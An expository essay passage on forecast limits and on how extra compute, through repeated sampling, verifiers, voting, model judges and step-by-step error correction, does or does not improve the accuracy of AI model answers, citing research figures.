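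The two sides also define predictability differently. Lorenz asked how long two almost identical states of the atmosphere stay similar. The GraphCast study defines predictability as the time after which adjusting the starting conditions no longer improves the forecast. Both results could be right, because there may be starting conditions that give a good forecast for 33 days but that no realistic instruments could identify in advance.

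Even if forecast errors doubled steadily every two days, which is the more optimistic assumption, extending forecasts from ten days to a year would take measurements about 10^53 times more precise. Temperature has no value that exact, because it is an average over moving molecules. No computer could therefore work out from today's measurements whether it will rain in Berlin on the afternoon of 10 July next year. A forecaster can still be confident a year ahead that July there will be warmer than January, because that depends on the height of the sun and hardly at all on today's weather.

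## The quality of computation

The quality of a computation, as opposed to its amount, depends on whether the operations are accurate, whether they serve the right goal, and whether anything checks the results. For example, a weather forecast can be wrong despite perfect measurements and a fast computer if the program adds a number it should subtract.

A machine with a fast algorithm and good data can still make mistakes in carrying out the algorithm or apply it to the wrong question. For example, a navigation program with a complete map and an efficient search method will find the wrong route if it looks for the shortest one when the driver wanted the quickest.

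### Many attempts, one answer

The simplest way to turn extra compute into better answers is to try many times. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *k* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* = 0.01, that is 63% for 100 attempts and more than 99.99% for 1,000. But the machine has to return one answer, so there must be a way to recognise a correct one.

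Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and a fraction *f* of the wrong ones. An accepted answer is then right with probability

*p* / (*p* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

If 1% of attempts are right (*p* = 0.01) and the verifier accepts all right answers and 2% of wrong ones (*f* = 0.02), then 10,000 attempts contain about 100 right answers, all accepted, and 9,900 wrong ones, of which 198 are accepted. About 34% of the 298 accepted answers are therefore right. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) points out that making more attempts does not change this percentage, because it adds right and wrong answers in the same proportion.

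Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance of ending up with a right answer if the machine picks one accepted answer at random and fails when the verifier accepts none. With *s* = *p* + *f*(1 − *p*), the share of attempts that the verifier accepts, it is (*p*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*). For the same example:

| Attempts | At least one is right | The chosen answer is right |
|---|---|---|
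| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 8.8% |
| 100 | 63% | 32% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 34% |

At first, the imperfect verifier is almost as good as a perfect one. Later it sets the limit. For 99% of accepted answers to be right, it would have to accept only about one in every 10,000 wrong answers.

The formula for *k* attempts describes a single problem. Applying it to the average *p* of a set of easy and hard problems overestimates the share solved, as Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts*. In Iyengar's example, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters solves problems from the mathematics test MATH 27% of the time on average. The formula predicts that ten attempts would solve 96% of the 128 problems, but they solve only 61% because the model almost never solves 44 of them.

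### The studies of 2024

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had the same Llama model attempt each MATH problem up to 10,000 times. The share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% after 100 attempts to 98.4% after 10,000. But the usual ways of choosing one answer from the attempts, by majority vote or with a model trained to score solutions, found a right answer for only 40.5% of problems after 100 attempts and 41.4% after 10,000, at best.

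Extra attempts seemed to help much more where automatic tests could check the work. One model fixed 15.9% of a set of real software bugs with a single attempt and 56% with 250 attempts. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. However, Brown and colleagues used the same tests to choose the programs and to grade them, so a faulty program that passed the tests counted as a success.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (first published as *Inference Scaling fLaws*), Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used the short tests from the benchmark HumanEval to choose programs and a much larger set of tests to grade them. Programs that passed the short tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. Several weak models could not have matched a single attempt by OpenAI's GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts.

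Stroebl and colleagues also found that if a faulty program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best policy for the four models they compared was to stop after at most five attempts, even ignoring the compute each attempt uses. Programs for easy problems pass the tests early, so the programs accepted later are mostly for hard problems, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong.

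Iyengar's HumanEval results seem at first to contradict this, because only 1.5% of the wrong programs from the weak model Vicuna-7B passed the short tests, against 31% of those from GPT-4o. Strong models make subtler mistakes, but they also make fewer of them. If a strong model is right 85% of the time and a weak one 10%, then at these pass rates about 95% of the strong model's programs that pass are right, compared with about 88% of the weak model's.

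### Voting

When there is no verifier, a program can run a model many times on the same question and return the most common answer. Bay and Yearick show that, as the number of attempts grows, the vote settles on whichever answer the model gives most often. With thousands of attempts, the vote is almost always wrong if the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, but almost always right if the right answer comes up only 20% of the time and no wrong answer exceeds 5%. In their analysis of 256 attempts by a small Llama model at each of 500 mathematics problems, at least one attempt was right for 88% of the problems, but the vote's accuracy levelled off at 45% after about 64 attempts.

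Voting among a model's answers works best when its wrong answers differ, and reasoning makes them agree more often. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran Alibaba's Qwen3 models with written reasoning switched on and off. For the smaller model on MATH problems, two wrong answers to the same problem agreed 38% of the time without reasoning and 51% with it. Reasoning increased agreement in all ten comparisons. But it also made the models wrong less often, and on MATH problems voting removed about a quarter of the remaining errors with or without reasoning. Giving more weight to confident answers did not reliably beat a plain vote in any of 280 combinations of method, model and test.

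Using different models does not guarantee different mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

The usual correction for correlated errors counts *n* votes as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent votes, where ρ is the correlation. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) calculates that with ρ = 0.3, eight votes count as 2.6. Even a million votes would count as no more than 3.3.

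### Models as judges

Language models can also judge answers, but they share mistakes too. Iyengar found that, of 11,015 wrong answers to MATH problems, a third were accepted by at least six of eight such judges. Taking a majority of nine verdicts instead of one raised the acceptance of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, and of wrong ones from 50.7% to 53.4%. With many attempts, extra verdicts help only if they raise the ratio of the acceptance rate for right answers to the rate for wrong ones. Here the ratio fell, and the share of problems solved hardly changed. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, nine verdicts cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter, and the share of questions solved with 64 attempts each rose by 4.8 percentage points.

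A judge can also do harm by rejecting correct answers. An agent given one attempt per bug fixed 32.5% of a set of software bugs. When it submitted only the fixes that a judge rated at least 50% likely to be correct, it fixed 25.1%, because the judge rejected some good fixes and the agent had no others to submit.

Most of the benefit of choosing among attempts comes from the early attempts. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, examined 185 collections of scored answers. In the median collection, picking the highest-scoring of ten answers came within about three percentage points of the best accuracy this method reached.

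### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

A machine can also spend extra compute on a single longer chain of reasoning, which usually helps, but not always. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested models on trivial questions, such as how many fruits someone with an apple and an orange has, with irrelevant statements about probabilities added. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, was right almost every time with little or no reasoning, but only 85% to 90% of the time with long reasoning. The accuracy of DeepSeek's R1 fell from 70% in its shortest answers to 30% in its longest when the question contained five distractions.

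Claude's result is stronger evidence than R1's that longer reasoning can lower accuracy, because Claude's accuracy fell both when it chose how long to reason and when the researchers set the amount. R1's accuracy fell only when it chose the length itself, so confusion may have caused the long answers rather than the reverse. On standard arithmetic tests, accuracy stayed high however long the models reasoned.

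Sometimes a model finds the right answer and then abandons it. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, interrupted six open models at many points in their reasoning and had them answer 16 times at each point. On average, final accuracy was 9 percentage points lower than at the best point, and 64% of the reasoning came after that point. Picking the highest of many noisy measurements probably exaggerates this gap. The gap was 17 points on GPQA, where a guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, and less than 2 on MATH. Finding the best point requires knowing the right answer.

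However, lucky guesses do not seem to be the whole explanation. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) found that models reasoning about images reached a right answer and then lost it on 11% of multiple-choice questions, but on 24% of questions with no options to guess from. According to *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), models start to overthink after about 2,000 tokens on easy problems and 8,000 on hard ones. Many of the models in these studies were small or date from 2025, so the exact figures may not apply to current leading models.

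### Machine-checked proof

Formal mathematics comes closest to having a perfect verifier. Lean checks every step of a proof against fixed rules, so *f* is almost zero. Even if a model finds a proof only once in a million attempts, the program can discard the failures and keep the proof that passes. Stroebl and colleagues treat proof checkers as the exception to their limit, because extra attempts can keep producing correct results as long as the model has some chance of finding them.

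This is one reason mathematicians could accept AI proofs in 2026 without trusting the models that wrote them. Lean could in principle contain a bug, but the part that checks proofs is small enough for experts to inspect. A more likely problem is that the formal statement differs from what people meant. If someone forgets to require a number to be greater than zero, a model may prove or refute the statement using zero, and Lean will accept the result.

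### Errors in long chains

If each step of a task has a 99% chance of going right and no mistakes are corrected, the chance of getting through 100 steps without a mistake is 0.99^100, or about 37%. For 1,000 steps, it is about one in 23,000.

Small improvements in accuracy per step can greatly increase the number of steps a machine can complete. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculate that a machine with accuracy *p* per step can complete about ln *s* / ln *p* steps with probability *s*. For a 50% chance of success, that is 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%.

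Their experiment tested whether models can carry out a plan without slips. They gave each model a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Without written reasoning, almost all the models got the first total right, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Models also became more likely to err after seeing mistakes in their own earlier answers, which the researchers showed by planting errors in the record. Models that reasoned before answering did not have this weakness, and OpenAI's GPT-5 could add up more than 2,100 numbers in one turn.

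Agents often get worse as a task goes on. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long tasks to 44% in the last third, and agents rarely recovered from a mistake. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), one Qwen3 model completed 75.8% of short tasks but only 22% of tasks four times as long. It would have completed 33% of the longer tasks if each were like four short ones in a row.

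*Beyond pass@1* suggests that this happened because one mistake makes the next more likely. Linked errors alone cannot explain it, because they make a run without mistakes more likely. Two steps that each succeed 90% of the time will both succeed 81% of the time if they are independent, but 90% of the time if they always succeed or fail together. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) measured this effect in a simulated household, where multiplying the accuracies of the steps underestimated how often runs had no mistakes. The later parts of long tasks are probably also harder, for example because the agent has to work from a longer record.

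### Correcting each step

Errors need not accumulate if a machine corrects each step before starting the next. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, their program shows the model only what it needs for that move and asks again and again until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability *p* and there is only one wrong alternative, the right one wins with probability

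*p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*).

With *p* = 0.99, this gives:

| Lead required | Wrong moves | Chance of finishing without a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 votes | 1 in 9,802 | practically zero |
| 3 votes | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 votes | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Requiring a lead of four votes takes about 4.1 votes per move on average, so about four times the compute makes an otherwise hopeless task almost certain to succeed. Meyerson and colleagues completed the whole puzzle without a mistake and found that fairly small models without special training in reasoning were good enough. Their program also discarded answers with warning signs such as bad formatting, because these were more likely to contain other errors.

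Correcting each step also works much better than repeating the whole task. In the 100-step task, requiring a lead of two votes at each step roughly doubles the compute and raises the chance of success from 37% to 99%. Spending the same compute on two complete attempts gives a 60% chance that at least one is right, and still requires a way to choose between them.

The method needs a task that someone has already divided into small steps, and the right answer at every step must be more likely than any particular wrong one. If the model's most likely answer is wrong in even one of the million positions, extra votes make failure more certain. An ordinary program can also solve the Towers of Hanoi without mistakes. Many tasks people want a language model to do, such as drafting a contract, do not divide into steps with one right answer each.

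### Rounding

Rounding is another source of error, because computers store numbers with limited precision. In one common 16-bit format, a program that keeps adding 1 gets stuck at 2,048, because the format cannot represent 2,049, which is rounded to 2,048. Training can get stuck in the same way when it adds tiny adjustments to much larger parameters.

In 2015 Suyog Gupta and colleagues trained image-recognition networks with 16-bit numbers. With ordinary rounding, some networks stopped learning because most adjustments to their weights rounded to zero. The researchers then rounded up or down at random, so that an adjustment of 0.3 of the smallest step became a full step 30% of the time and zero otherwise. This kept the adjustments right on average, and the networks did almost as well as with 32-bit numbers.

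### Can compute buy quality?

A machine can use more compute to improve the quality of its answers by checking them repeatedly, but how much this helps depends on how often the checks make the same mistakes. Suppose again that one attempt in a hundred is right and the verifier accepts 2% of wrong answers. If each check errs independently, a second check raises the share of accepted answers that are right from 34% to 96%, and a third raises it to 99.9%. If the same wrong answers pass every time, the share stays at 34% after any number of checks. If half of those wrong answers always pass, the share can never rise much above 50%.

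*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) similarly divides errors into bias, a tendency towards a particular wrong answer, and variance, inconsistency between attempts. Combining attempts reduces variance but not bias. The study found that variance caused a larger share of errors when models reasoned for longer, which should make combining attempts more useful. This is compatible with Althoubi's finding that reasoning makes wrong answers agree more often, because Althoubi compared reasoning with no reasoning, not long reasoning with short.

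More compute can therefore improve quality when the errors are random slips or come from rounding. It can also help in mathematics and board games, where fixed rules let a machine check its own results. For ordinary written solutions, it helps up to a point. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a checker that looks for errors in smaller and smaller pieces of a solution. With more compute, the checker caught more wrong solutions until the gains levelled off. Companies can also use compute to train a better judge, but they need examples that someone has already marked correctly.

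Extra checking doesn't help when the checker shares the mistake. In *Verification Trap* (2026), a program used tests written by a model to choose among 64 candidate solutions to programming tasks that contained a false premise. Increasing the number of tests from 5 to 30 made almost no difference on one set of tasks. On another, it reduced how often the program passed over a correct solution by only about 2.6 percentage points. The extra tests mostly repeated the same misunderstanding. Similarly, a machine with unlimited processing could test every consequence of a customer's instructions, but it would still have to ask the customer to learn that "shortest" meant "quickest".
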